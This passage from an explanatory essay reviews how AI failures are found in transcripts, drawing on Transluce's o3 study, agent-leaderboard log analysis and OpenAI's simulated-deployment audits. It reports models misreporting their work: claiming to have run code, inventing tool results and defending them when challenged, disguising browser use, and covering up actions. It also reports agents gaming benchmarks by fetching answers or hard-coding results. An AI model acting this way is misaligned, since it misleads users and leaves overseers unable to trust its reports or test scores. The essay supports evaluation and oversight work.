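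Once OpenAI suspected a cause, its coding agent, Codex, helped a lot by comparing training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for sounding nerdy scored outputs higher for mentioning the creatures, and the habit had spread to replies without the nerdy personality. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, and employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing it.

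### Searches that mixed people and software

In April 2025, Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. Human testers and investigator agents held over a thousand conversations with the model, and Transluce used Docent to look for surprising behavior in them. The model claimed to have run Python code even though it had no tool for running code, and when users challenged these claims, it often invented more details to defend them. OpenAI's earlier o1 and o3-mini made similar false claims. The discovery was important, but it came from these methods combined. It doesn't show that Docent would have found the problem in ordinary conversations, where few users ask a model to prove that it ran its code.

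In a larger project, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) looked mainly for problems that don't show up in benchmark scores. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, which produced 21,730 transcripts and cost about $40,000. They then used Docent to check 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks against written criteria for problems such as violated instructions, failed tool calls and shortcuts.

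In eight cases on AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, an agent had looked up the benchmark's answers in its Hugging Face dataset or in an online paper. On two scientific benchmarks, agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Agents handling airline bookings sometimes charged the wrong credit card. Few of these problems were visible in the scores, since a web agent gets zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a user's card number.

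Kapoor and colleagues describe these behaviors as previously unreported. However, their criteria for shortcuts already included searching for benchmark answers online, so the finding is new for these agents, but Docent was counting cases of a failure somebody had already thought of. The team checked a sample of Docent's flags by hand, which shows how many of the flags were right but not how many cases Docent missed.

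The team's best candidate for an unexpected discovery is a fault in TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark. It came with an agent whose instructions included worked examples, and the log analysis showed that some of these were test questions. The team had already paid to evaluate the agent and had to throw out the results. Anyone could confirm the leak by comparing the examples with the test, without having to judge whether a model had misbehaved.

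Log analysis in general has mostly found faults like this. For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of transcripts closely and compared their findings with reports from organizations such as METR, Apollo Research and AISI. They sorted the problems into 15 groups. Seven concern whether a score reflects what the agent can do, five concern whether that ability would carry over to real use, and three concern unsafe behavior.

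Some of the measurement errors were large. A scoring bug in METR's HCAST tasks led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and overly strict answer ranges in CORE-Bench led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. In their own study, Kirgis and colleagues examined how often agents completed the same airline task in all five attempts. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered the measured reliability of leading agents by nearly 50%.

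Test faults may dominate because they are easier to find and confirm than a model's rare misconduct. A broken test affects every agent that attempts it, so even a small sample is likely to include several examples. Repairing the test also gives a clear before-and-after comparison.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's production evaluations come closest to a routine search for unknown failures before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues start from real ChatGPT conversations with an older model. They remove everything after one of the user's messages, have the new model write the next reply, and run an automated audit of the results for new kinds of misbehavior. A judge then estimates how common each known kind will be after release.

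Simulated conversations avoid much of the artificiality of tests. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests. It classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.4% for real ones.

The audit's one discovery is "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT across the GPT-5 models they studied, and they report that the audit would have revealed calculator hacking before release. They ran that analysis after the behavior had reached users, so it gave OpenAI no advance warning, but it shows that the audit can detect a fairly common failure of this kind. The discovery led OpenAI to include a test for the behavior in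 its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The method predicted the rate of one GPT-5.4 failure closely but greatly underestimated another. The first, lying about tools, includes inventing tool results, as Transluce saw o3 do. GPT-5.2 had lied about tools 65 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 207. For calculator hacking, it predicted 1.7 per 100,000, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the real system, and suspect the cause was a sampling setup that they have since fixed.

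An error that large would also make a new behavior harder to discover. At a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, 200,000 simulated replies would contain only three or four cases, which an audit could easily overlook, instead of the roughly 70 expected at the real rate.

Williams and colleagues also audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misbehavior. They had predicted that none would occur at a rate of about 0.003% or higher. A behavior at that rate should appear about 20 times in the sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Whether the result supports their prediction therefore depends on whether the audit catches any behavior that appears at least ten times. The evidence that it does is mostly the calculator hacking, which was much more common.

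GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 were also the models in which users noticed goblins appearing in metaphors. The audits did not count this as a new misalignment, which is reasonable because the metaphors don't deceive anyone. An audit can therefore correctly report no new misalignment in a model that has picked up a conspicuous new habit. Finding every change would require looking for more than misalignment, which would produce a longer list of findings.

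The method has other limits. The main study left out business customers, coding sessions and conversations with attached files, and it simulated only one reply at a time. Because it relied on a sample, it was also likely to miss very rare failures. The cover-ups by Claude Mythos Preview were rare enough for most simulations to miss, and they occurred while the model was using tools, which is the hardest kind of work to reproduce.

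### Why the record is hard to compare

Published studies don't establish how many failures clustering finds compared with scored summaries, or whether either method works better than waiting for complaints.

These methods are hard to compare, mainly because developers publish discoveries and seldom publish searches that found nothing. Suppose one method produces three discoveries in ten searches and another produces three in 300. If both teams report only the discoveries, the methods look equally good. Most reports also omit how many hours people spent reading transcripts, even though the methods are meant to reduce that time.

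Failures that a search misses are even harder to count, because they become known only when something else reveals them. Anthropic came across its fourth break-in only because it was gathering transcripts for METR. A company with no such reason to look again would have kept believing its search was complete.

It is also hard to separate a method's contribution from its users' skill. Every discovery in the table required a person to recognize that something was wrong, and some required a good question first. A fair test would give one group of readers a ranked list and another group random transcripts from the same collection, and count the real failures each group found in the same number of hours. Zhong and colleagues compared reading orders this way, but used fixed rules instead of readers.

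Counting discoveries would favor whichever method had the easier failures to find, because the methods are applied to different kinds of failure. Users see far more conversations than any sample contains, so they are good at noticing a widespread change in tone, but they can't report what an agent has hidden from them. Also, the people who report a tool's successes have usually built it, and they choose which collections to try it on.

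Williams and colleagues published results that count against their own method, which researchers rarely do. They registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 before its release and revised them afterward, before anyone on the team had looked at the real results. They later corrected two errors that had each made their method look better than it was. In the corrected analysis, the simulation did no better on average across 20 categories than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had.
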